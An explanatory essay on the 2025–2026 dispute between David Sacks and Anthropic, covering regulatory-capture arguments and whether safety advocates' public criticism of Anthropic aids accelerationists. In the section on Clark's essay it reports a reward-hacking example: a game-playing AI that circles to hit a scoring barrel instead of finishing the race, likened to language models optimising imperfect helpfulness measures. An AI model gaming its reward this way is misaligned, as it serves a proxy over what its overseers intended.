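# Do public splits among AI safety advocates help their opponents? The attacks on Anthropic and the calls for unity

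## The October 2025 dispute between David Sacks and Anthropic

AI safety advocates are people and groups who think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and who push for caution, research or regulation. Their main opponents in American politics are accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI fast and with little regulation. In October 2025 the dispute between the two camps focused on Anthropic when David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of frightening the public to get rules that would suit it. Many safety advocates thought the accusation was false, but a good number of them also had serious complaints about Anthropic and had to decide what to say about the company in public, and when.

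Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is a frontier AI company, one of the few (OpenAI and Google are others) that train the most capable models. Its leaders warn that such models could do great harm. It publishes its own rules, called the responsible scaling policy, on which safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. Dario Amodei is its chief executive. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, is a co-founder and in 2025 was head of policy. Amodei put the company's annualised revenue in October 2025 at $7 billion, up from $1 billion nine months before. Axios' *New AI battle* raised the question of whether it is hypocritical to express fear of a technology while raising and spending billions to advance it.

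Sacks is a venture capitalist who co-founded the firm Craft Ventures and co-hosts the technology podcast "All-In". In October 2025 he was a White House official. The press called him the "AI czar", but his formal title, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2025), was Special Advisor for A.I. and Crypto. He held it as a special government employee, a status for temporary staff who may work up to 130 days a year and keep private income. He gave up the post on 26 March 2026 and, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. In September 2026 CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) called him "top Trump adviser on AI", while Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, called him a former czar and an outside adviser with direct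 access to the president. These descriptions are broadly consistent, since he had left the job but kept his influence. He was still repeating the accusation in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), sits on the same council. He made an earlier version of Sacks's argument in a 2023 essay. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at his firm, was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI when the dispute began.

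### The quarrel over state laws

The accusation stemmed from a fight over preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress added a clause to the president's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Under a later draft, states would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws or lose access to $42 billion in federal broadband funds, according to Senator Maria Cantwell, who led the opposition. The White House argued that fifty sets of rules would cause chaos and slow American companies in a race with China. Sacks, Microsoft and Meta backed the measure, according to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

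Opposition to the moratorium was very broad. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Negotiators tried to save the clause by cutting it to five years and exempting some laws, but that deal collapsed during the all-night session, and the Senate struck the clause on 1 July. Anthropic had also opposed the moratorium, calling it "too blunt". It objected that Congress would stop the states from acting without putting any federal rule in their place. The company agreed with the White House on the principle of a single national standard, and said so repeatedly.

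Anthropic then backed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects whistleblowers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law applies only to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and that its stricter requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

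Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, three weeks before it became law, and was the only major AI company to do so. It argued that the leading companies already published most of this voluntarily, but that competition might tempt them to publish less if the law did not require it. The bill would therefore add little work for Anthropic, and Amodei seems to have expected suspicion that the company wanted to stifle competition. He said in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that he liked the bill's distinction between large and small firms because Anthropic did not want to do so "or even just be accused" of it.

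Anthropic had been less supportive of SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, than of SB 53. In *AI #138 Part 2*, an issue of a weekly newsletter that safety advocates read closely, Zvi Mowshowitz recalled that Anthropic demanded changes to weaken SB 1047 and still did not endorse it. He also noted that Sacks had praised SB 53 as a possible model for a national law the week before he attacked Anthropic.

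### Clark's essay and Sacks's reply

On Monday 13 October Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), the text of a talk he had given at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. He begins by recalling how, as a child, he was afraid of shapes in his dark bedroom, then turned on the light and saw a pile of clothes or a lampshade. He compares humanity in 2025 to that child, except that the light now shows "true creatures", AI systems that are powerful and somewhat unpredictable. He adds that some people are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is only a tool.

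The optimism in the title has a narrow meaning. Clark defines a technology optimist as someone who expects that developers can build artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as able as people across the board), perhaps soon, and a pessimist as someone who thinks this is impossible. He says he came to his view reluctantly, after a decade of watching new abilities appear whenever researchers applied more computing power, and that he sees no technical obstacle ahead. He is also hopeful that people can make such systems work for them, though he does not think success is certain.

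Clark's fear comes from the way developers make AI systems. He argues that these systems are "grown" more than built, because engineers set the starting conditions and something develops that is too complex for anyone to have designed. He mentions Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before, and which sometimes acted as though it were aware of being a tool. His main example dates from December 2016, when he and Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote about a program that was learning to play a boat-racing video game by trial and error. The researchers assumed that earning points would lead it to finish the race. Instead it kept circling back to hit a high-score barrel, spinning into walls and catching fire along the way, because hitting the barrel earned points. Clark sees no difference in kind between that boat and a language model trained to satisfy an imperfect measure of helpfulness.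 He worries more because AI systems have begun to write parts of the code for their successors.

His proposals are modest by comparison. He wants AI companies to spend less time pressing their own theories of disaster and more time listening to others, including labour groups and religious leaders. He also wants the public to make demands of the companies. People anxious about jobs should "force us to share economic data"; people worried about children's safety or mental health should force the companies to monitor for harm and publish what they find; and people afraid of systems with the wrong goals should force them to disclose information about such systems.

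Clark does not ask for a pause in development, for licences, or for limits on "open" models that anyone can download and run. He names no bill and does not say whether states or Congress should act. He does argue for having disclosure rules ready before a crisis. He writes that public debate makes "far more drastic policy changes" possible, that a crisis would give policymakers "air cover", and that some crisis will surely come. A reader who already thought Anthropic was scheming could take this passage as a plan to exploit a crisis.

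Sacks answered on X the next day, quoting Clark's post. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He did not address anything Clark had proposed. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported the post for Bloomberg that afternoon. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is meant to restrain, often by shutting out smaller rivals. On Sacks's theory, fear produces strict rules that Anthropic can afford to comply with but startups and makers of open models cannot.

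Clark replied mildly that Anthropic had learned from its startup customers to favour simple rules with a threshold that exempts small firms, and that transparency was best handled federally. He compared transparency to labelling on food and medicine. He described SB 53 as a lightweight law that would produce evidence for a later national one, and he offered to work with Sacks's team. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark told Bloomberg the attack was "perplexing", since the company and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas.

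Within days, Sacks's complaint shifted from market power towards loyalty. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025), a Bloomberg column, suggested that the administration was going after the company for its principles. Sacks denied this and pointed out that the White House had just approved Claude for government use. He objected instead that Anthropic had chosen to position itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration". This complaint had some basis, since Amodei had supported Kamala Harris for president and had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord".

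Reid Hoffman's defence of Anthropic on 20 October probably made it easier to see the dispute as partisan. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, is a large donor to the Democrats and a partner at Greylock, which he said has invested in Anthropic. He called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said that some other labs clearly disregarded safety, which reporters took as aimed at Elon Musk's xAI. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports Sacks's reply that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against the president. Musk agreed in one word. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes Sacks's further claim that the real issue was Anthropic's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states.

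Amodei published his own answer the next day. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) mostly lists areas of agreement with the administration: a $200 million defence contract, praise for the president's AI Action Plan and for Vice President JD Vance, and support for building more power plants. On the moratorium, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had objected to a single proposal, which the Senate then rejected 99 to 1. On startups, he said that tens of thousands of them were customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the $500 million exemption in SB 53. His claim that the law therefore applies only to the largest companies is a little too strong, since smaller developers of frontier models also have duties under it, though lighter ones. He pushed back only once, arguing that selling advanced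 chips to China endangered American leadership far more than any one state law. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* judged that the company had kept its old positions but was under pressure to do damage control. Amodei did not mention Clark's essay or the possibility of a catastrophe.

### Safety groups under attack in the same week

The week was harder for the nonprofit groups that lobby for AI regulation than for Anthropic, which could look after itself. Krishnan, sharing one of Sacks's posts, attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said was trying to "sneak in" laws for the whole country through California. He also asked the groups how many of their staff thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was below 10%, and why so much of the money for forecasting AI progress came from funders such as Open Philanthropy, a large charitable foundation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh,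 an AI risk researcher whom Sacks's post had annoyed, publicly conceded part of this criticism. He wrote that parts of the field had relied too heavily on very short timelines and that its forecasters had not always drawn on a wide enough range of expertise.

OpenAI was the other source of conflict. In August it had served two subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents or testimony, on Encode, a nonprofit that helped draft SB 53, and on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin made this public just before Clark's essay appeared. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that, according to Calvin, a sheriff came to his home and OpenAI wanted his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that OpenAI had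 subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, tied the subpoenas to Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. Several groups had opposed the same restructuring, Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. That explains OpenAI's interest in Musk's money better than its questions about a state transparency bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career.

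*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025), a TechCrunch article published on 17 October, discussed Sacks's and Kwon's accusations together. Both men had suggested that safety advocates were fronts for a company's commercial interest or for a hostile billionaire. Many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff approached would speak only anonymously, for fear of retaliation.

The advocates largely agreed that Clark was sincere, and even an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon called it obvious. They were more divided over Anthropic's conduct. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quoted the safety commentator Liron Shapira from a recent debate. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's staff were worried, but thought this made things worse, because if the worried people are building AI, everyone else may feel entitled to do the same. His opponent,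 Rob Miles, was friendlier to the company but still thought it would be better if nobody were working towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz called Sacks's charge a plain falsehood, and in the same passage described Anthropic as mostly "deeply disappointing" to people trying to pass AI laws. He told readers on every side not to be provoked.

Roon, meanwhile, joked that he could run a better campaign against AI than the people who feared it, because they spent all their time fighting one another. Advocates who defended Anthropic that week risked seeming to vouch for it, while those who criticised it risked giving Sacks his next quotation. Advocates who thought Sacks was wrong about Anthropic, but also thought the company was doing something dangerous, had to decide whether to say both in public.

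## The argument that AI safety warnings serve large companies

Long before people worried about chatbots, economists had described the kind of scheme that Sacks accused Anthropic of. The best-known account is Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, published in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Accelerationists have applied it to AI since at least June 2023, when Marc Andreessen based part of an essay on it.

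### Yandle's model

In the 1970s Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for a federal council on wages and prices. He expected regulators to know too little economics and businesses to want costly rules removed. Instead, many of the regulators knew economics quite well, and some industry representatives feared he would get the rules removed. Yandle concluded that businesses often want regulation, because a carefully designed rule can protect them from competitors while appearing to serve only the public.

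His example is the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for it on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, also like it because customers have to come to them when the legal sellers are shut. The two groups don't have to meet or agree on anything. Officials are content because the law is easy to administer.

In a point that matters for AI, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) argued that bootleggers usually care more about a rule's details than its principle. They want less competition but have no objection to drinking, so they would not support a ban on drinking on Sundays. The details of a rule can therefore reveal their influence. Yandle's clues included stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, and rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result. The scrubber rule of the 1977 Clean Air Act had both features.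 It made every new coal-fired power plant install expensive equipment to clean its exhaust, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, because the rule removed much of the reason to buy cleaner coal from the West.

### Andreessen's baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, applied the two roles to the AI debate, using national Prohibition as his example instead of Sunday closing. His baptists are people who believe that AI threatens human existence, and he grants that they are sincere. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open-source competitors. A month later, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that a firm would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs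 people", former officials on its payroll and staff to go through compliance checklists just to be in the business. A startup with ten employees cannot pay for all that, which gives companies with billions in revenue an advantage.

Andreessen thinks the bootleggers win because they are cynical operators and the baptists are naive. His evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US banking law. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger. He does not estimate how large they would have grown without the Act, so the case shows at most that the law failed to shrink them.

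Andreessen also departs from Yandle on whether the Baptists succeed. Yandle's Baptists get what they asked for, since the bars do close, while Andreessen's are left "wondering where their drive for social improvement went so wrong". If an AI law made a catastrophe less likely and also helped Anthropic, a safety advocate could reasonably support it. Andreessen therefore needs to show that the law would fail at its purpose, which does not follow from Yandle's model.

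Andreessen also questions the baptists' motives. He suggests that developers who warn about their own work may be boasting, and quotes the mathematician John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He says people with salaries or grants to study AI risk are probably bootleggers in disguise, and he calls the wider community an apocalyptic cult. These last two explanations are hard to reconcile, since cult members believe what they preach. The writer Alan Jacobs, annotating Andreessen's essay, followed a link attached to the remark about salaries and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

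A test that disqualifies anyone with money at stake would also disqualify Andreessen. His firm, a16z, backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to TIME. It has since used the baptists-and-bootleggers model against advocacy groups while explaining why it built its own political operation. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argued that industry insiders were themselves promoting the story that AI safety is a paid influence campaign.

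### The steps of the capture argument

The argument that Andreessen and Sacks share has four steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Company leaders warn of catastrophe, and the public and legislators become more afraid of AI. The evidence would have to separate the effect of these warnings from other reasons for fear, such as worry about jobs.
2. The fear produces rules that legislators would not otherwise have passed. The history of a particular bill could show this, if it revealed who drafted the text and whose votes changed.
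3. The rules cost small firms more than large ones, in proportion to their size. The text of the law and firms' spending on compliance would show whether this is so.
4. Large companies gain more from weaker competition than they lose by complying. Showing this would take figures on new firms and market shares before and after the law, and a comparison with some place that has no such law.

These are all claims about effect, and they could be true even if every executive who issued a warning were sincere. When Sacks called Anthropic's conduct a "strategy", he added a claim about motive: that the company spreads fear to get the rules. Supporting that claim requires internal documents, witnesses, or a pattern of lobbying in which the company backs strict rules only where they hurt its rivals. The motive could also exist without the effect, if a company sought a law that favoured it but got one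 that mostly burdened it.

People well outside Sacks's circle have made versions of both claims. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes a claim about effect, blaming fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI "less transparent and more consolidated". Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want to let Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Mattera (2026), in *What Are the AI Giants Really Up to?*, questions motive, arguing that if Amodei and his peers literally believed their warnings, they would talk about dismantling AI and not only about slowing it down. This inference is weak, because someone who expects rivals to continue anyway may sincerely prefer a slowdown that binds everybody. Mattera also suspects that the companies want either toothless self-regulation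 or guardrails expensive enough to price out upstarts, though evidence for one would count against the other.

None of this settles whether the warnings are true. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning gives listeners no reason to change their minds in either direction. A company can profit from a warning that is true, as locksmiths profit from the fear of burglary. Sincerity does not settle the question either. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) accepted that insiders who sound the alarm believe what they are saying, but thought this gave no one else a reason to believe it.

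Andreessen agrees that attacking people's motives is not enough. He also argues that AI cannot decide to kill anyone because it is not alive and has no goals, and that the fear of it is untestable. Safety advocates have to answer these as arguments about AI. Clark's racing boat is a partial answer to the first argument, because it shows that a system can go wrong without being alive.

### "A DMV for AI"

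Sacks and Amodei argued over regulatory capture more or less directly in August 2026. According to Fortune, the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast that "multiple people I trust" had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic might at some point be the only private company in the world. Baker took this as proof that Anthropic wanted to decide, together with the government, who could use very powerful AI. Sacks called the remark "hubristic" and repeated the charge of capture. Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, replied that the story was "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself. The remark is very weak evidence about motive while it rests on hearsay from unnamed people, though it would be real evidence if a witness came forward.

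Amodei answered in a long post on X that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as capture, while people elsewhere tend to see it as a check on corporate power. He wrote that the truth depends on what a given rule contains. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has favoured exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the computing power it requires.

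Sacks replied that any AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state office that issues driving licences, which Americans associate with long waits. Models would queue for testing and approval, he wrote, while China accepted no such limits. This complaint is different from capture, because an approval queue would delay any company with frontier models to release, including Anthropic. The queue would help Anthropic only if delay hurt challengers more, for example by exhausting a startup's money, or if the agency came to favour companies it knew well. Both could happen, so Sacks's worry about capture is stronger against a licensing agency than against disclosure rules.

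Jeremy Kahn, who wrote Fortune's account, thought Sacks was offering a false choice. Big restaurant chains probably cope with regulation more easily than family businesses, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so the comparison is weak evidence about how many AI developers would survive an expensive approval process.

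Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so the law is a good test of Amodei's reply. Its computing threshold of 10^26 operations normally excludes startups that build products on another company's model. Its revenue threshold exempts young companies that train their own frontier models from the heavier duties. The law is therefore stricter for established firms than for newcomers, which by Yandle's clues is the reverse of a bootlegger's rule. Amodei's reply holds for SB 53, but SB 53 is a disclosure law, so this does not establish who would bear the cost of a testing agency.

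SB 53 could still fit a subtler version of the bootlegger argument. Yandle observed that firms that already use a technology tend to favor rules requiring it. Anthropic has to do little to comply, while any large rival that had published less has new work to do. But that would give Anthropic an advantage over other large companies, and Sacks's complaint was about startups.

The other steps in the argument also have little support. Baker blamed Amodei's warnings for the public's dislike of AI, while Amodei blamed "a crisis of trust" in the industry. A month later, Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". None of them offered evidence that could separate one cause from another.

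The rules may not have depended on fear created by Anthropic. In *Anthropic Against Itself*, Leicht called SB 53's success "somewhat politically overdetermined either way", meaning it would probably have passed without the company. The Senate's near-unanimous vote against the moratorium also suggests that demand for state laws went far beyond Anthropic.

Anthropic's annualised revenue reached a reported $65 billion in August 2026, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025. Fortune gives strong demand for the company's coding tools as one cause. That is much more plausible than crediting SB 53, which took effect in between, as someone who reasoned as Andreessen did about the banks might do.

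Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir and runs the venture firm 8VC, has made a version of the charge that does not depend on compliance costs. At a Reuters event in September 2026, he objected to people close to Anthropic and OpenAI funding outside groups that campaign for stricter rules, and said he did not want "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy" (Open Magazine, *AI Safety or Market Control?*, 2026). Generous exemptions in one law do not answer this objection, because people with enough influence to write them may also be able to remove them. But the objection applies equally to campaign money on the other side, such as the accelerationist fund Leading the Future.

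Lonsdale is also an investor in Anthropic and says he is proud of it. He would presumably profit if the company captured its regulators, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as a competitor's jealousy. This makes him more credible as a critic, but it doesn't give him direct knowledge of what Anthropic's leaders intend.

### Alexander's rebuttal

Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following among safety advocates, disputes the claim about motive in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). By October 2026, when he wrote the piece, AI companies were openly talking about slowing down, and cynics said they were doing so to advertise how powerful their products were, to distract people from nearer harms, or to capture their regulators. Alexander calls all three explanations "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

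He first cites people who have no company that would profit from their warnings. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, quit Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Most of the surveyed researchers make their living from AI research and would have little to gain from a clampdown on it, though Andreessen might call some of the people in these examples professional doomers.

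Alexander also argues that the leaders held these views before they had companies. Amodei took part in a discussion of AI safety strategy in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, and a 62-page record of it survives. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he hoped AI developers could cooperate on safety as more of them joined in. Page Hedley, the policy adviser he hired that year, suggested a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise more money and win. The 2013 discussion is Alexander's best evidence, because Amodei could hardly have been planning then to protect a business he founded years later.

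Finally, Alexander says that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". He has a point, since telling the world that your product may kill everyone is a risky way to seek protection from startups. But companies sometimes follow foolish plans, so this reason is weaker than the other two.

Taken together, this evidence seriously weakens the idea that Anthropic's leaders invented the danger to win favourable rules, which is the natural reading of Sacks's phrase "based on fear-mongering". It doesn't address the claim that safety warnings benefit large companies whatever the motive. Andreessen had already accepted that baptists can be sincere, and even right, and still provide cover for somebody else's profit. The evidence also doesn't rule out a milder claim about motive. A man who has worried about AI since 2013 and now runs a company that investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026 may come to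 prefer the safety rules that suit it, perhaps without noticing. Critics can test this claim law by law, and the evidence for it on SB 53 is weak.

### Why sincere warnings can lose their force

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, also rejects the idea of a fear-mongering plot and thinks well-meaning people made Anthropic's decisions on their merits. But he worries about the company's credibility. Anthropic wants to be a neutral authority on what AI is doing in the world, but it also lobbies for particular laws and keeps its distance from the Trump administration. He argues that it can no longer do all three at once.

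Many safety advocates hope that a "warning shot", a small disaster or a near miss, will persuade politicians to act. Somebody first has to trace the incident to AI, and a frontier company is well placed to do it because it can see how people use its models and normally has a commercial reason not to raise false alarms. But once the company lobbies for rules that alarming findings would support, opponents suspect it of choosing the most alarming ones to publish, and they discount whatever it releases. The company then has a reason to publish even more alarming findings. Leicht's example is Anthropic's report on a cyber-espionage campaign that hackers ran using its coding tool, Claude Code. Critics attacked the report as serving an agenda.

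A sceptic who suspects Anthropic of choosing what to publish can discount its warnings heavily, even if the company has exaggerated nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he thinks Anthropic would publish an alarming report with 80% probability if a danger were real and 20% if it were not. The report should then multiply his odds that the danger is real by four. If he instead thinks the company would find something alarming to publish 60% of the time even without a danger, the same report should multiply his odds by only about 1.3.

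Leicht thinks Anthropic should cut back on politics, because other people can lobby but very few can supply this information. He admits that cutting back would bring little benefit for some years, since opponents would still disbelieve the company. Anthropic expects AI to transform the world within a few years, so it may reasonably feel that it cannot wait. Leicht mentions that a company that keeps lobbying could publish research that prompts more obviously neutral people to check it. This can work only if sceptics do not see those people as Anthropic's allies.

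## How public criticism could help or hurt opponents

Sceptics who distrust Anthropic will also distrust anyone they take for its ally, so public criticism of the company can help safety advocates by showing that they are independent of it. But it can also give accelerationists something to quote, or leave the company with few defenders while the White House is attacking it for supporting a law.

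### The case for unity

*Hot take*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety advocates write, argues that the movement is far too "sectarian". The post, which seems to date from about May 2024, complains that people keep leaving powerful organisations to protect their principles and lose their influence by doing so. Its examples include Jan Leike, who had just left OpenAI, Paul Christiano, who had left earlier and founded a research centre, and the founders of Anthropic, who also came from OpenAI.

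The post gives two main reasons for staying. The first is that researchers need huge amounts of computing power to test safety ideas, and only the largest companies have it, so worried people should put up with colleagues who may be deceitful. The second is that people who raise the alarm too early lose credibility when nothing happens, and prediction markets at the time put human-level AI about eight years away.

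The post wrongly predicted that Anthropic would lose relevance for lack of computing power. One reply came from a DeepMind employee whom METR had influenced from outside the company. Another pointed out that the head of a regulator can affect AI companies more than a middling executive inside one can. Anyone who had followed the post's advice against leaving AI companies in 2021 would have stayed at OpenAI. The post does not object to people criticising the companies, including Anthropic.

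By June 2025 the blogger awestover had decided that it was a mistake to attack Anthropic on the grounds that Amodei puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 25% and is building it anyway. Awestover argued for restraint because someone with true beliefs and inconsistent actions is still better placed than someone with false beliefs, and may need time to change course. Critics who punish the inconsistency push people back towards the false beliefs. Companies do have an incentive to respond this way, because one accused of hypocrisy can either stop building or stop warning, and it is much cheaper to stop warning.

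Few people seem to have publicly asked safety advocates to soften their criticism of Anthropic after Sacks attacked the company in October 2025. Hoffman's defence of Anthropic is the nearest well-known example, but he did not ask its critics to hold back. Nolan reported that Hoffman also named Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as companies trying to deploy AI "the right way", so he was vouching for most of the industry.

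Calls for a broader coalition may even favour public criticism of Anthropic over restraint. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that advocates should turn the public's anxiety and anger into political action, and much of that anger is aimed at AI executives. A coalition built on it would probably criticise Amodei too. No organised camp seems to have wanted silence about Anthropic, so the case for restraint rests mostly on the specific ways criticism might do harm.

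### How criticism could do harm

Critics risk supplying opponents with quotations. Albergotti's Semafor article of 17 October 2025 shows how this could happen. He described Sacks's attack and gave his own view that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Then, under the heading "Room for Disagreement", he turned to Liron Shapira's debate with Rob Miles. Shapira agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincere, so he sided with Albergotti on Sacks's main claim. A hurried reader would still have seen him listed as the opposing view in an article that defended the company.

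The article also left out most of Shapira's point. In Albergotti's paraphrase, Shapira called Anthropic's mission hypocritical because the company benefits from framing safety as a problem. That sounds a lot like Sacks, who accused Anthropic of making AI look too dangerous. In the transcript of the debate, Shapira makes nearly the reverse complaint, that Anthropic makes the danger look too manageable. He says AI companies benefit when people see safety as the kind of problem you can hand to a team while everyone else builds more powerful models. The companies promise to do their best, he says, and nobody discusses whether the problem can be solved in time. He calls this "tractability washing", which means making a problem look more solvable than it is.

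Miles was not sure how solvable the problem is, and he disagreed with Shapira about what worried people should do. Miles wanted some of them on the companies' safety teams, telling colleagues over lunch that nobody is close to controlling a superintelligence, while Shapira wanted most of them outside, lobbying to stop anyone from building one. They agreed more about what Anthropic should tell governments. Miles wanted the company to admit that it was racing because others were, and that it would be better if everybody stopped. He compared it to a man stuck to the bumper of a car rolling towards a cliff. Shapira added that the man should tell everyone he is only jogging because he is stuck, and that he hopes somebody stops the car. This kind of criticism is hard for Sacks to use because the critics want Anthropic to warn more loudly.

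Nothing in Albergotti's article suggests that Sacks or his allies had picked up Shapira's words. A more damaging quotation for an accelerationist to use would have been Shapira's remark elsewhere in the debate that "fear mongering is good", which he made while complaining that the public is too calm, not while criticising Anthropic. But advocates do sometimes give opponents the exact phrase to use. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group Pause AI US, told Shapira that what Mowshowitz does is "like, the definition of regulatory capture".

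Criticism could also make companies less willing to support regulation. The White House attacked Anthropic within weeks of the company's endorsement of SB 53. If safety advocates attack it too, other companies may conclude that endorsing a law will anger opponents of regulation without winning support from safety advocates.

Staff are most of what advocates can offer a company or withhold from it. awestover advises researchers who insist on making AI more powerful to do it at Anthropic, and Miles pointed viewers of a careers video to the safety teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A campaign that persuaded such people to stay away would probably hurt Anthropic more than critical articles would. But this is an argument for rewarding good conduct, and a critic can praise a company for endorsing a bill while attacking it over something else. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026),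 for example, credits the company with bold and costly stands and calls some of its other conduct deeply disappointing.

Legislators may also hear conflicting advice. In the same post, Mowshowitz doubted that a draft bill leaked from Anthropic was better than passing nothing. A legislator who wants to vote for safety finds the best-known safety-minded company disagreeing with a writer who had defended it against Sacks, and an opponent can say that safety advocates do not know what they want. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for NPR listeners, already described a range of competing voices instead of two sides.

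This problem seems manageable, since conservative and liberal groups that agree on very little else defeated the moratorium together. Legislators need advocates to agree about the current vote, which they can do without agreeing about Anthropic. If Mowshowitz had kept quiet about the leaked bill, some legislators might have assumed that safety advocates wanted it.

### Criticism as evidence of independence

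Mowshowitz had already used advocates' complaints about Anthropic to defend the advocates against Sacks. In mid-2025, during the fight over the moratorium, the hosts of the "All-In" podcast spent much of an episode attacking the company and its supposed allies. They presented Anthropic as part of a single campaign for global control of AI, along with former Biden officials, Open Philanthropy and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good and funds much AI safety work.

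Mowshowitz replied that the people in this supposed conspiracy were often unhappy with one another. Anthropic had not asked for a pause, Amodei wrote long essays on the need to beat China, and the company tended to play down catastrophic risks in public. Many people worried about AI thought the company had largely sold out, because its caution so obviously suited its business. It would be strange for a front to make these complaints. Mowshowitz also noted that the hosts had agreed several times that AI could threaten human existence, and he offered to talk to them on or off the air.

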